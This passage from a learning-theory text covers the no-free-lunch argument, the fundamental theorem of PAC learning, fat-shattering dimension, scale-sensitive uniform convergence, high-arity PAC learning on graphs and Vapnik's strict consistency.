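The no-free-lunch argument shows that no learner, even an improper one, can learn a class with infinite VC dimension, even in the realisable setting. We already know that such a class lacks uniform convergence, but that alone does not rule out learners other than ERM.

Suppose H shatters a set of 2n points and the learner gets n examples. Let D be uniform on the 2n points, and choose the correct label of each point by tossing a fair coin. Whatever labels come up, some hypothesis in H matches all of them, so the problem is realisable.

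The learner sees at most n of the points, so at least half are unseen. The labels it sees carry no information about the others, so it is wrong on each unseen point with probability 1/2. Averaged over all labellings, its expected risk is therefore at least 1/4, so there is at least one labelling for which its expected risk is 1/4 or more.

If p is the probability that the risk is at least 1/8, the expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8, because the risk never exceeds 1. An expected risk of 1/4 therefore implies that p is at least 1/7. For example, halfspaces in 1,000 dimensions have VC dimension 1,001. So for any learner with 500 examples, there is a distribution on which some halfspace makes no errors, but the learner has at least a one in seven chance of misclassifying at least an eighth of new cases.

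When the dimension is infinite, we can choose many more than 2n shattered points. If we choose 100n, the sample misses at least 99% of them, so the learner's expected risk is at least 0.495, which is hardly better than guessing. Increasing n doesn't help, because we can always choose a larger shattered set.

This is consistent with the earlier example in which the loss was the k-th binary digit of θ. There, a learner could succeed by always choosing θ = 0, even though the loss class had infinite VC dimension, because no choice of labels could make θ = 0 a bad answer. In yes-or-no prediction, every answer is wrong under one of the two labels, so no answer is safe in advance.

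### The fundamental theorem

We can now put the parts together. For a class H of yes-or-no predictors under the 0–1 loss, the following are equivalent:

1. H has finite VC dimension.
2. H has uniform convergence.
3. ERM is a successful agnostic learner for H.
4. Some learner succeeds for H in the agnostic setting.
5. Some learner succeeds for H in the realisable setting.

Statement 1 implies statement 2 by the bound from Sauer–Shelah, symmetrisation and Massart's lemma. Statement 2 implies statement 3 by the three inequalities for a representative sample. Statement 3 implies statement 4, and statement 5 follows because realisable problems are a special case of agnostic ones. Statement 5 implies statement 1 by the no-free-lunch argument. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Manfred Warmuth connected VC dimension to Valiant's model in this way in 1989.

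Under this theorem, any class that can be learned to a modest accuracy with clean labels can also be learned to a high accuracy, even with noisy labels. Suppose that for some n, a learner with n examples has more than a 6/7 chance of a risk below 1/8 on every realisable problem. Then H cannot shatter 2n points, so its VC dimension is less than 2n, and ERM can learn H to any accuracy, at any confidence and with arbitrary labels.

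Noisy labels raise the number of examples needed from roughly d/ε to d/ε². The theorem also places no limit on computing time, as Valiant's original model did. Finding the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes can take far too long even when the class has a small VC dimension. The equivalence also depends on having two labels and a 0–1 loss. With infinitely many labels or a general loss, a class can be learnable without uniform convergence.

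### A condition on measurability

The proof that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence uses the probability that the largest difference between empirical and true risk exceeds ε. If the class is uncountable, the set of samples where this happens may not have a well-defined probability, so the proof needs a further assumption. Textbooks usually assume that the probability is well defined. Rectangles and halfspaces satisfy this assumption because those with rational parameters form a countable set and approximate all the others at every point.

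*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is necessary. The paper's class is a chain of sets, each contained in the later ones, so it can't shatter two points and has VC dimension 1. Every set in the chain has probability zero except the whole interval from 0 to 1. Yet the union of the probability-zero sets has outer probability one, meaning that every measurable set containing it has probability one.

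The learner outputs the earliest set in the chain that contains all its "yes" examples, or the whole interval if no smaller set does. It never makes a mistake on its sample. But if the correct answer is always "yes" and all n examples fall inside the union, the learner picks a set of probability zero and is wrong about almost every new example. For every n, the set of samples on which this happens has outer probability one.

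Earlier examples of this kind relied on the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute. Campos and colleagues need only the standard axioms, but they show only that one learner fails, and another may succeed on the same class. Pestov, in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011), proved that under Martin's axiom, which is weaker than the continuum hypothesis, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, with no measurability condition. The no-free-lunch direction needs no such condition either, because it uses only distributions on finitely many points.

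## How does the answer change for real-valued predictors?

Suppose each hypothesis gives a papaya a number between 0 and 1, its predicted probability of being tasty, instead of a yes-or-no answer, and suppose this number never falls as softness rises. Even on a single papaya, these predictors can take infinitely many values, so the number of possible labellings is infinite. But two predictors that differ by 0.001 on every papaya have almost the same risk, so we can count predictors up to a chosen precision.

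### Covers in place of labellings

Given n points and a radius r, a cover is a finite list of functions such that, for every function in the class, some function on the list is within r of it at all n points. The listed functions, called representatives, need not belong to the class. The covering number N(r, n) is the length of the shortest cover, maximised over all choices of n points.

For the rising predictors and r = 0.05, we can round each prediction to the nearest of the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. A rounded predictor still never falls as softness rises, so the nine places where it can move up a level determine it. On 10,000 papayas there are about 3 × 10³⁰ rounded predictors. Only the logarithm of this number, about 70, enters the bound on the gap.

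A cover of the predictions also gives a cover of the losses. Under the absolute loss |h(x) − y|, moving a prediction by r moves the loss by at most r. If F is a loss class with values in [0, 1], replacing each loss with its representative changes R_S(F) by at most r, and Massart's lemma takes care of the representatives. After symmetrisation, the expected one-sided gap is at most

2r + √(2·ln N(r, n)/n).

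For the rising predictors under the absolute loss with r = 0.05, this is 0.22 with 10,000 papayas and 0.115 with a million. It can fall below 0.1 only if we choose a smaller radius, but any radius works if the sample is large enough. In 1991 Richard Dudley, Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn proved that a bounded class has uniform convergence exactly when ln N(r, n)/n tends to zero for every r > 0.

### The fat-shattering dimension

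Covering numbers are hard to compute for most classes. In *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997), Alon, Ben-David and colleagues replaced covering numbers with a dimension that Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire had introduced to learning theory a few years earlier.

Fix a scale γ > 0. A class shatters the points x₁, …, x_d at scale γ if there are thresholds t₁, …, t_d such that, for each of the 2^d ways to mark the points high or low, some function f in the class satisfies

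f(xᵢ) ≥ tᵢ + γ/2 if xᵢ is high, and f(xᵢ) ≤ tᵢ − γ/2 if xᵢ is low.

Each point can have its own threshold, but the thresholds must stay the same for all 2^d markings. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters in this way. Older texts, including the 1997 paper, put the high and low values a full γ from the threshold, so their dimension at scale γ is the dimension at scale 2γ here.

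For functions with values 0 and 1, this dimension equals the VC dimension at every scale up to 1. For other classes, it can grow as the scale shrinks. For example, a predictor that rises with softness can mark a firm papaya high and a softer one low only if the softer papaya's threshold is at least γ above the firm one's. All the thresholds must lie between γ/2 and 1 − γ/2, so at most 1/γ of them fit. The dimension of these rising predictors is 10 at scale 0.1 and 100 at scale 0.01.

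Alon, Ben-David and colleagues also show why the definition needs a scale. Their example is the class of all functions on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … with 0 ≤ f(k) ≤ e^(−k). This class has uniform convergence, because the functions are too small at large k for their differences there to affect an average much. Yet it would shatter every finite set if high values only had to lie above the threshold and low values below it, by any margin. At scale γ it can shatter only the numbers k with e^(−k) ≥ γ, so the dimension is 2 at scale 0.1 and 4 at scale 0.01.

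Their theorem states that a bounded class has uniform convergence exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale γ > 0.

One direction follows from the earlier shattering argument. If the dimension is infinite at scale γ, then for every sample size some distribution has an expected gap close to γ or larger.

The other direction needs a counterpart of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. We round all values to b levels and take a family of functions in which any two differ by at least two levels at some sample point. We then pair the functions arbitrarily. With only n sample points and fewer than b² pairs of levels, many of the function pairs must take the same two levels at the same point x. Splitting these pairs gives two smaller families, one with the lower level at x and the other with the higher. If both shatter a set with the same thresholds, the original family also shatters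 that set with x added.

Each split makes the families smaller by a factor of about nb², while the number of shattered sets, counted together with their thresholds, at least doubles from the smaller families to the larger one. No shattered set has more than d points, where d is the dimension at a scale proportional to r. This limits the number of shattered sets, so ln N(r, n) is at most of order d·ln² n. Since ln² n is negligible compared with n, the class has uniform convergence. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that ln n could replace ln² n.

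### Convergence at a fixed scale

Some classes have a finite dimension only at coarse scales. One example is the class of all functions from descriptions of papayas to [0, 0.1]. Every average of such a function lies between 0 and 0.1, so no gap can exceed 0.1. But if the descriptions vary continuously, the function that is 0 on the sample and 0.1 everywhere else has a gap of 0.1, however large the sample. The class therefore lacks uniform convergence, but its sample averages are still accurate enough if an error of 0.1 is acceptable.

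A class has uniform convergence at scale γ if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size, the same for every distribution, beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's empirical risk is within γ + ε of its true risk. More data can reduce ε but not γ. The class of all functions into [0, 0.1] has this property at scale 0.1 and at no smaller scale. Its fat-shattering dimension is infinite at every scale up to and including 0.1, and zero above it.

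If we know only that the dimension is finite at scale γ, we cannot in general guarantee a gap smaller than γ, because the dimension may be infinite at every finer scale. The 1997 proof guarantees only a gap of at most about 12γ. In *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, first published in 1998, Bartlett and Long reduced the factor from 12 to any number above 2.

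The remaining factor of 2 came from using packings. A packing at distance γ is a family in which any two functions are more than γ apart at some sample point. If a packing is as large as possible, every function in the class is within γ of one of its members, so the packing is also a cover of radius γ. The bound on the gap contains twice the radius, which is 2γ here, and reducing this to γ requires a cover of radius γ/2.

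In 2023, Bartlett and Long corrected another part of their paper, on predicting values that a function in the class generates without noise. Their method found each value by binary search, testing first whether it was above 1/2, then whether it was above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first result, and so on. The guarantee for each test held only if the threshold was fixed before drawing the data, but the later thresholds depended on the data. This is the same mistake as applying Hoeffding's inequality to a hypothesis chosen from the sample. The corrected method tests every threshold on a fine grid and combines the results, and it has a better error bound than the original.

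### Why a learner can reach γ/2

A learner can do better than the largest gap suggests. For the functions into [0, 0.1], a learner that predicts 0.05 for every papaya is always within 0.05 of every hypothesis, so its excess absolute loss is at most 0.05. No learner can guarantee a smaller excess loss when descriptions vary continuously. If coin tosses decide whether each papaya's label is 0 or 0.1, some hypothesis matches all the labels, but any prediction for an unseen papaya has an expected error of at least 0.05.

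ERM can do worse than this simple rule. If every label is 0.1, ERM may output the function that equals 0.1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere, which has an excess loss of 0.1.

Long (2001), in *On Agnostic Learning with {0, ∗, 1}-Valued and Real-Valued Hypotheses*, proved that a finite dimension d at scale γ is enough for agnostic learning with excess absolute loss γ/2 + ε, for any ε > 0, using on the order of d/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors. This settled the scale for learning but left a factor-of-2 gap in the scale for uniform convergence.

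Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, removed that factor in May 2026. They proved that, for a bounded class and any γ > 0, the following are equivalent:

1. The fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above γ.
2. The class has uniform convergence at scale γ.
3. Some agnostic learner achieves excess absolute loss γ/2 + ε for every ε > 0, given enough examples.

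The first statement excludes γ itself because of classes like the set of all functions into [0, 0.1]. For γ = 0.1, this class satisfies all three statements even though its dimension at scale 0.1 is infinite.

The proof constructs a cover of radius just above γ/2 without using a packing. Suppose a representative g is within γ/2 + s of every function in a group at all n points. For each function f in the group, mark a point "up" if f is at least γ/2 above g there, "down" if it is at least γ/2 below, and leave it unmarked otherwise. Any set of points on which these partial markings produce every pattern of "up" and "down" has at most d points, where d is the dimension at scale γ. By an earlier theorem about partially defined functions, there is a fairly short list of complete markings such that each partial marking agrees with one of them wherever it is defined.

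We now move g up or down by s/2 at each point, following the complete marking chosen for f. At a point marked "up", f was at most γ/2 below g and at most γ/2 + s above it, so f is within γ/2 + s/2 of the new representative. The same bound holds at points marked "down". Each round therefore halves the excess s. With predictions in [0, 1] and γ = 0.1, we can start from the constant 1/2, which has radius 0.5. After six rounds the radius is about 0.057, close to the limit of 0.05. The logarithm of the number of representatives grows only like ln² n, as in the 1997 bound.

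The cover also gives a learner, which takes 2n labelled papayas and a new one and builds a cover of radius γ/2 + ε on all 2n + 1 without using the labels. It then picks the representative with the lowest loss on the first n papayas and outputs its prediction for the new one. Some representative is within γ/2 + ε of a nearly best hypothesis at all these points, and there are few enough representatives that each one's losses on the two halves of the sample are similar. The new papaya comes from the same distribution as the second half, so the guarantee also applies to it.

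Uniform convergence doesn't guarantee that ERM learns with an excess loss of γ/2, as the functions into [0, 0.1] show. Aiyer and colleagues write in their introduction that learnability follows from uniform convergence through ERM, but their proof uses the cover-based learner instead.

The table shows what each work guarantees when the dimension is finite at scale γ. It omits the additional error that more data can remove.

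| Work | Largest gap | Excess absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997 | 12γ | – |
| Bartlett and Long, 1998 | 2γ | γ |
| Long, 2001 | – | γ/2 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, May 2026 | γ | γ/2 |

### The binary sample size at the smallest scale

Aiyer and colleagues need about d/ε² examples for a gap of γ + ε, but with extra logarithmic factors. In 2025 Roberto Colomboni, Emmanuel Esposito and Andrea Paudice had obtained the same order as for yes-or-no classes, but with a larger multiple of γ in the error. In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues achieved both together. If the dimension at scale γ is a finite number d, all gaps are at most γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ once n is at least of order

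(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues first construct a cover whose size does not depend on n. A cover that must be accurate at every sample point generally has to grow with the sample, so they allow each representative to be wrong on a small fraction of the points. They again start with partially defined functions. A learner that sees enough examples labelled by such a function f can output a complete function that nearly agrees with f. To build a list that works for every f, they give the learner randomly guessed labels. Guessing every label correctly is very unlikely, so they use a learner whose output depends on only a few of the examples and guess only those labels. The chance of landing near any given f is then large enough for a finite list to cover them all. The halving argument turns these lists into covers of radius γ/2 + ε for real-valued functions, with distance measured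 as the root mean square over the sample.

The next step is chaining, which earlier removed the logarithm from the binary bound by approximating each function through finer and finer covers. For binary classes, the radii and the distances between successive representatives shrink to zero, but here the radii shrink only to γ/2. Two representatives of the same function can lie γ/2 away on opposite sides of it, and so be γ apart, however fine the covers are. A standard chaining bound would therefore give a gap of 4γ.

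They solve this by aligning the covers. Suppose a function is within R of its current representative y and within a smaller radius r of the next one, x. All functions in the overlap of these two balls also lie in a ball of radius r whose centre z is within √(R² − r²) of y, so we can replace x with z without losing accuracy. With R = 0.06 and r = 0.055, the distance from y to x can be as large as 0.115, but the distance from y to z is at most 0.024. As both radii approach γ/2, the distance between successive representatives now tends to zero. Moving the centres makes the covers larger, but this changes only the constant in the bound. The paper credits ChatGPT with the fact about overlapping balls.

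No better order is possible if we know only d and γ. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues show this by adding a function from a hard-to-estimate yes-or-no class of VC dimension d to an arbitrary function whose values vary by less than γ. The arbitrary function contributes a gap of γ at every sample size, as in the example with [0, 0.1], so the hard class must be estimated to within order ε.

The theorem can be loose for particular classes. The rising predictors have dimension about 1/γ at scale γ, so the theorem bounds their gap by γ plus a term of order 1/√(γn), which is of order n^(−1/3) even with the best choice of γ. But a rising predictor is an average of threshold rules, one for each level t, that say whether the prediction is above t. Under the absolute loss with yes-or-no labels, its gap is therefore no larger than the largest gap for threshold rules, which is of order n^(−1/2). With a million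 papayas and constants left out, the theorem gives 0.01 and the direct argument gives 0.001. The theorem is weaker here because it uses the dimension at only one scale.

### Comparing generative models

The exact scale matters for a question about generative models, such as programs that produce images. Such a model is a probability distribution q over possible outputs, and its makers want q to be close to the true distribution q*. One way to measure the distance is to choose a class F of bounded test functions and find the one whose expected values differ most:

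d_F(q, q*) = sup_{f in F} |E_q[f] − E_{q*}[f]|.

If F contains all functions into [0, 1], this is the total variation distance. Aiyer and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows two candidate models completely but has only a sample from q*, and must choose the model closer to q*.

If F has a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, the sample averages of all the test functions are accurate simultaneously, so the evaluator can estimate both distances. Without this condition, the evaluator can still use the single test function f that best separates the two candidate models. One average is easy to estimate, and the evaluator picks the model whose expected value of f is closer to the sample average of f.

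Suppose this picks q₁ although q₂ is closer to the truth. Ignoring sampling error, the expected values of f under q₁ and q₂ are then both within d_F(q₂, q*) of the true value. The two candidates are therefore at most 2·d_F(q₂, q*) apart, and by the triangle inequality q₁ is at most three times as far from the truth as q₂.

Aiyer and colleagues prove that either the evaluator can estimate the distance to any accuracy, or no method can guarantee a factor below 3. Researchers already knew the lower bound of 3 for total variation. To extend it, Aiyer and colleagues draw many separate batches of points from a large shattered set. Let γ be the scale at which the dimension changes from infinite to finite. Shattering lets a test function separate any group of batches from the others by almost γ, and uniform convergence at scale γ keeps any two batches from differing by much more than γ. Distances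 between mixtures of batches are then almost exactly γ times their total variation distances. With the older bound of 2γ, the upper and lower bounds on these distances would differ by a factor of 2, and the argument would not prove the factor of 3.

The result applies to infinite sets of outputs. If the set has only N outputs, on the order of N/ε² samples are enough to estimate any such distance between bounded averages. This bound is little help for images, since even black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels have N = 2⁷⁸⁴. Aiyer and colleagues leave open how the number of samples grows with N as the required factor falls from 3 to 1.

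### Open questions about covers

Aiyer and colleagues also settled the 1997 conjecture. If the dimension is finite at every scale, ln N(r, n) grows no faster than order ln n at any fixed radius r. If the dimension is finite only above some scale γ*, ln N(r, n) grows in proportion to n when r is below γ*/2, and no faster than order ln n when r is above 2γ*. When r is between γ*/2 and γ*, it grows almost as fast as ln² n for some classes. Nobody knows whether such growth also occurs when r is between γ* and 2γ*.

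The covers in the October paper have log-size at most of order d·ln³(1/ε) at radius γ/2 + ε. A single logarithm is enough at larger multiples of γ, and Alon, Hanneke and colleagues ask whether it is also enough at the smallest radius. If it is, the order of their sample size would not improve, because chaining already keeps the extra logarithms out of it.

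## Does the argument hold for correlated data such as graphs?

Suppose the newcomer wants to learn which islanders are married to each other. The answer is a graph, with a vertex for each islander and an edge between any two who are married. Even for very simple graphs, we can't fit this into the theory by treating each pair of people as an example labelled "married" or "not married" and drawing pairs independently from a distribution over pairs.

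### Drawing people instead of pairs

Suppose the islanders live two to a house, only housemates marry, and there is no limit on the number of houses. For every set of houses, the class contains the graph in which exactly the housemates in those houses are married. Nobody has more than one neighbour in any of these graphs. Yet for any N houses, the class includes every possible labelling of the N pairs of housemates. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, and by the no-free-lunch argument no learner can succeed on independently drawn pairs.

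Coregliano and Malliaris use a class of this form to motivate *high-arity PAC learning*, which they introduced in 2024. In their setting, the learner draws m people independently from a distribution μ and sees every edge among them. The test pair is also two independent draws from μ.

The distribution can then no longer concentrate on pairs of housemates, as it did in the no-free-lunch argument. Consider a learner that predicts a marriage only for couples it has seen. If two housemates have probabilities p and q under μ, they form the test pair with probability 2pq, and at least one of them is missing from the sample with probability at most (1 − p)^m + (1 − q)^m. Since p(1 − p)^m is at most 1/(em), summing over all houses bounds the expected error by 2/(em), or about 0.74/m. With 100 draws, the expected error is below 0.75% for any μ.

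Seeing every edge also helps. For example, people might be drawn from seven married couples, with all 14 equally likely. A learner that splits 100 draws into 50 separate pairs misses any given couple about 60% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if it sees every edge among the 100 draws.

### Loss and noise on a graph

The total loss of a hypothesis h is its expected loss on a fresh pair,

L_μ(h) = E[ ℓ(h, (x, x′), y) ], with x and x′ drawn independently from μ,

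where y is the label of the pair. The empirical loss is the average over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs in the sample. Pairs with a person in common are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality for independent losses does not apply to this average.

McDiarmid's inequality still gives a bound when the data are the pairs in a sample of m people. Replacing one person changes the losses on m − 1 pairs, which moves the average loss by at most 2B/m if each loss lies in [0, B]. For a fixed hypothesis, the probability that the empirical risk differs from the true risk by more than ε is therefore at most 2·exp(−mε²/(2B²)). With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and B = 1, this bound requires 4,239 people, while the one that Coregliano and Malliaris derive from Azuma's inequality requires 16,955. Those 4,239 people supply about nine million labels, but the guarantee is only as good as Hoeffding's for 1,060 independent examples.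 The bound depends on the number of people rather than the number of pairs because a hypothesis that is wrong about one very sociable person may be wrong about thousands of pairs at once.

Graphs also need a new definition of noise. In ordinary agnostic learning, the adversary chooses a distribution over labelled examples and draws from it independently, but drawing labelled pairs independently would bring back the original problem. Coregliano and Malliaris let the adversary choose any distribution over labelled graphs that is *exchangeable* and *local*. Exchangeable means that renumbering the people does not change the distribution, and local means that groups with no one in common are independent.

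By the Aldous–Hoover theorem, every such distribution can be described by giving each person some visible and some hidden features, giving each pair its own random number, and making the pair's label a function of both people's features and that number. For example, whether two islanders are friends might depend on their ages, which the learner sees, their sociability, which it does not see, and chance. If we replace pairs with single examples, the exchangeable and local sequences are exactly the independent, identically distributed ones, so the definition includes the ordinary agnostic setting.

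### One set of people, or users and films

A service that predicts which films its users will like has data that form a graph joining users to films, where users and films come from separate distributions. The learner draws m users and m films and sees all m² labels between them. Coregliano and Malliaris call this setting *partite*, and the setting with a single set of vertices *non-partite*.

We can turn any non-partite problem into a partite one by making two copies of the population and keeping only the edges between the copies. This appears to make learning harder, because the learner no longer sees edges within a copy and the adversary may choose a different distribution for each copy.

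The reverse direction is easy, because a learner for the partite version can handle a single population by splitting a sample of 2m people into two groups of m and ignoring the edges within each group.

### The dimension of a slice

The VCN₂ dimension governs learning in this setting. If we fix one vertex, an islander v, each graph in the class gives v a set of neighbours, and these sets form an ordinary class of yes-or-no rules on the other islanders. The VCN₂ dimension is the largest VC dimension of these classes over all choices of v. For users and films, we fix each user and vary the film, then fix each film and vary the user, and take the largest VC dimension.

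In the housemates example, v has at most one neighbour, the housemate, so the VCN₂ dimension is 1. For the class of all graphs on an infinite population in which nobody has more than d neighbours, the VCN₂ dimension is d. In both cases the ordinary VC dimension is infinite.

For relations among k things, VCN_k is defined by fixing k − 1 of them and varying the last. The N stands for Natarajan, whose dimension replaces the VC dimension when there are more than two labels. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of points for which we can choose two different labels at each point so that the class produces every combination of these choices.

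Sets in the plane work the same way, with the two coordinates in place of the two vertices. The *slicewise VC dimension* of a family of sets is the largest VC dimension we get by restricting the family to a horizontal or vertical line. A line meets a convex set in an interval, so convex sets have slicewise VC dimension 2. Their ordinary VC dimension is infinite, because the convex hull of any finite set of points on a circle contains no other point of the circle.

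### Which properties are equivalent

The main theorems assume finitely many labels and a bounded loss that is zero for correct predictions and at least a fixed positive amount for wrong ones. The non-partite theorem also requires that swapping the two people not change the loss, and that the learner can fill in missing labels at random without favouring any hypothesis. The 0–1 loss meets all these conditions.

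| Property | Partite | Non-partite |
|---|---|---|
| Finite VCN_k dimension | equivalent | equivalent |
| Uniform convergence | equivalent | equivalent, but stated for the partite version |
| Agnostic learnability | equivalent | equivalent |
| Realisable learnability | equivalent | follows from the others (2024), equivalent (2025) |

These theorems cover hypotheses that depend only on the vertices, and every graph is such a hypothesis. If hypotheses can also use data attached to pairs of vertices, finite dimension is still enough for learning, but it is not necessary. Coregliano and Malliaris give an example where learning succeeds with infinite dimension.

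### From slices to uniform convergence

The proof that a finite dimension implies uniform convergence moves from the total loss to the empirical loss in stages. For users and films, the only intermediate quantity is the average loss over the m sampled users and the whole distribution of films.

The first step is to bound the difference between the total loss and this intermediate loss. For any one film, only the users vary, and they are drawn independently. The hypotheses restricted to that film form a class of dimension at most d, so the ordinary theorem bounds the expected largest gap for that film. The overall difference is the average of these gaps over films. The largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values, so the same bound holds for the expected largest difference.

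We bound the difference between the intermediate and the empirical loss in the same way, with the roles of users and films exchanged. For any one sampled user, the films are independent draws and the restricted class again has dimension at most d. Different users share the same films, but the bound still holds because we only average the expected gaps, and expected values add up whether or not the quantities are independent.

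For yes-or-no labels and the 0–1 loss, let Π(m) be the largest number of labellings that any slice of the class produces on m points. The two stages together give

E[largest gap] ≤ 2·√(2·ln(2Π(m))/m).

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(m) grows no faster than m^d, so the bound tends to zero for any distributions of users and films. Because the loss is bounded, McDiarmid's inequality implies that the largest gap is close to its expected value with high probability.

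The general version in Coregliano and Malliaris also requires the loss to be local, meaning that it depends on the hypothesis only through its prediction and a fixed penalty. Without this condition, a bound on the number of labellings would not bound the number of loss patterns.

The proof that uniform convergence implies agnostic learning still holds when the empirical loss is an average over correlated pairs, because the three inequalities it uses for a representative sample don't involve probability.

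### Where the proof needs a bounded loss again

To complete the equivalence, we must show that a learnable class has finite dimension. In the partite setting this follows from the no-free-lunch argument. If the films that one user v might like form a class of infinite VC dimension, the adversary can choose a distribution over users that always picks v, and a distribution over films that is spread over a large shattered set. This leaves an ordinary learning problem over films, which no learner can solve.

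In the non-partite setting, Coregliano and Malliaris first turn an agnostic learner for a single population into one for its partite version. The new learner receives m people from each copy of the population. For each i from 1 to m, it tosses a coin to choose the i-th person from either the first copy or the second. It has the labels of pairs from different copies and marks all other pairs "don't know". It then shuffles the chosen people and passes the result to the original learner. The marks must not favour any hypothesis. Under the 0–1 loss with two labels, a random label chosen by coin toss can replace each mark, because every hypothesis then has a one-half chance of being wrong about that pair.

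If a share p of the pairs keep their labels, the loss of each hypothesis h on the converted problem is

(1 − p)·C + p·(loss of h on the partite problem),

where C is the same for every h. The best hypothesis is therefore the same in both problems. In the simplest case p is 1/2, and in the general proof for graphs it is 1/16, so the original learner has to work to a finer accuracy.

The original learner still fails occasionally, but because the loss is bounded, each failure contributes a loss of at most B. If the overall probability of failure is at most εδ/(2B), then by Markov's inequality, failures add more than ε/2 to the average loss on at most a fraction δ of samples. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and B = 1, the allowed failure probability is 0.00025. With an unbounded loss, even failures this rare could dominate the average.

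The new learner tosses coins. To make it deterministic, we run it on one sample with every possible sequence of coin tosses, test all the resulting hypotheses on a second sample, and keep the best. Because the loss is bounded, each test is accurate with high probability, and the union bound extends this to all the tests together. If there are R possible sequences, the size of the second sample grows only with ln R, but the computing time grows in proportion to R. For B = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, each additional coin toss adds about 1,109 people from each copy to the second sample.

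The conversion works only with an agnostic learner, because the same pair of people can have different labels depending on which copy each person came from, and the converted sample may then fit no graph in the class. In 2024 this left open whether realisable learnability also implies a finite dimension in the non-partite setting.

### Counting graphs that differ

Coregliano and Malliaris (2025) proved in *A packing lemma for VCN_k-dimension and learning high-dimensional data* that the argument holds for correlated data such as graphs. Their proof uses a packing property, which requires that for every ε there is a number M such that, under any distribution μ, every hypothesis in the class is within ε of at least one of some M hypotheses in the class. M may depend on ε but not on μ.

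If a class of graphs is learnable under the 0–1 loss, a counting argument limits how many of its graphs can be far apart. Suppose that, for every graph in the class, a learner that sees the edges among m sampled people has error at most ε with probability at least 1/2. Take M graphs in the class, any two of which disagree on more than a fraction 2ε of pairs. By averaging, the learner succeeds on some sample of m people for at least half of these graphs. There are at most 2^(m(m−1)/2) patterns of edges among m people, so the learner has at most that many outputs on that sample. No output is within ε of two of the graphs, so M is at most twice this number.

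If the dimension is infinite, then for every N there is a person v whose possible neighbour sets shatter some set of N other people. Let μ put half its probability on v and spread the other half evenly over the N people. A test pair then consists of v and one of the N people with probability 1/2, so two graphs whose neighbour sets for v differ on at least a quarter of the N people disagree on at least an eighth of test pairs. We can choose exponentially many neighbour sets, as a function of N, such that any two differ by at least this much. For large N their number exceeds the limit on M, so the class is not learnable.

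The packing property also holds for convex sets in the plane if the two coordinates are independent. A fixed number of convex sets, which depends only on ε, is enough to approximate all the others.

### A sampled grid in the plane

In May 2026 Coregliano and Malliaris stated the uniform convergence theorem for the plane. The sample is a grid of m² points, formed by combining m horizontal coordinates drawn from one distribution with m vertical coordinates drawn from another. For any family of sets with slicewise VC dimension at most d, there is an m, depending only on d, ε and δ, for which the grid is accurate for all pairs of sets in the family at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The grid is accurate for a pair if the fraction of grid points on which the two sets differ is within ε of the probability that they differ at a random point of the plane.

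For convex sets, the two-stage bound shows that 42,000 coordinates on each axis are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Suppose we know which points of such a grid lie in an unknown convex set C. The smallest convex polygon around those points agrees with C at every grid point. Since both sets are convex, they differ with probability at most 0.1. The same grid works for every convex set.

Coregliano and Malliaris prove a more general version for families that may be hard to describe exactly. They assume that some rule turns any labelled grid into a simpler set with the same labels, as the polygon does here, and that these simpler sets have slicewise VC dimension at most d. Each set in the family can then be approximately described by a formula in ordinary arithmetic whose length depends only on d and ε.

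The argument requires the two coordinates to be independent. If all points come from a circle, the horizontal coordinate almost determines the vertical one. The polygon around n sampled points then contains every point of the sample but almost surely misses the next point drawn. If C is the whole disc, the polygon has zero training error and a true error of 100%.

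## Can learning succeed without uniform convergence, or faster than it predicts?

A class of yes-or-no predictors is learnable under the 0–1 loss only if uniform convergence holds. For other losses, ERM can succeed without uniform convergence, even in nontrivial cases, and other learners can succeed where ERM fails. Vapnik had tried to prove that ERM works only if uniform convergence holds, whatever the loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recount that he noticed trivial exceptions and added a condition to rule them out.

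### Strict consistency

We can build a trivial exception from the memorisers. Let each have a loss of 0.1 for a correct prediction and 1.1 for a wrong one, and add one hypothesis with a loss of 0.05 on every papaya. ERM always chooses the new hypothesis, which is the best choice under any distribution. But uniform convergence still fails because the memorisers remain in the class. If half of the papayas are tasty, the memoriser built from the sample has an empirical risk of 0.1 and a population risk of 0.6.

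Vapnik's condition requires ERM to keep working after we discard the good hypotheses. ERM is *strictly consistent* under a distribution D if, for every number c,

inf { L_S(h) : L_D(h) ≥ c } → inf { L_D(h) : L_D(h) ≥ c }

in probability as the sample grows. With c = 0.5, the new hypothesis drops out of the example. The remaining ones all have population risks of at least 0.5, but the lowest empirical risk among them is 0.1, so ERM is not strictly consistent.

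Vapnik proved that strict consistency under D is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence under D. The proof is short for a loss in [0, 1]. If no hypothesis has an empirical risk far below its population risk, then the infimum of the empirical risk over hypotheses with L_D(h) ≥ c cannot be far below the infimum of their population risk. It cannot be far above it either, because the law of large numbers applies to any single hypothesis whose population risk is near the infimum. For the converse, strict consistency at c = 0, 0.05, 0.10, …, 1 implies that on a large sample, probably no hypothesis with L_D(h) ≥ c has an empirical risk below c − 0.05 for any of these values of c. A hypothesis with a population risk of 0.33 then has an empirical risk of at least 0.25, and in general no empirical risk is more than 0.10 below its population risk.

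The theorem is correct, but a learner doesn't need strict consistency. Strict consistency requires the minimum empirical risk to converge to the minimum true risk even after the best hypotheses are removed from the class, whereas a learner only has to find a good hypothesis in the full class.

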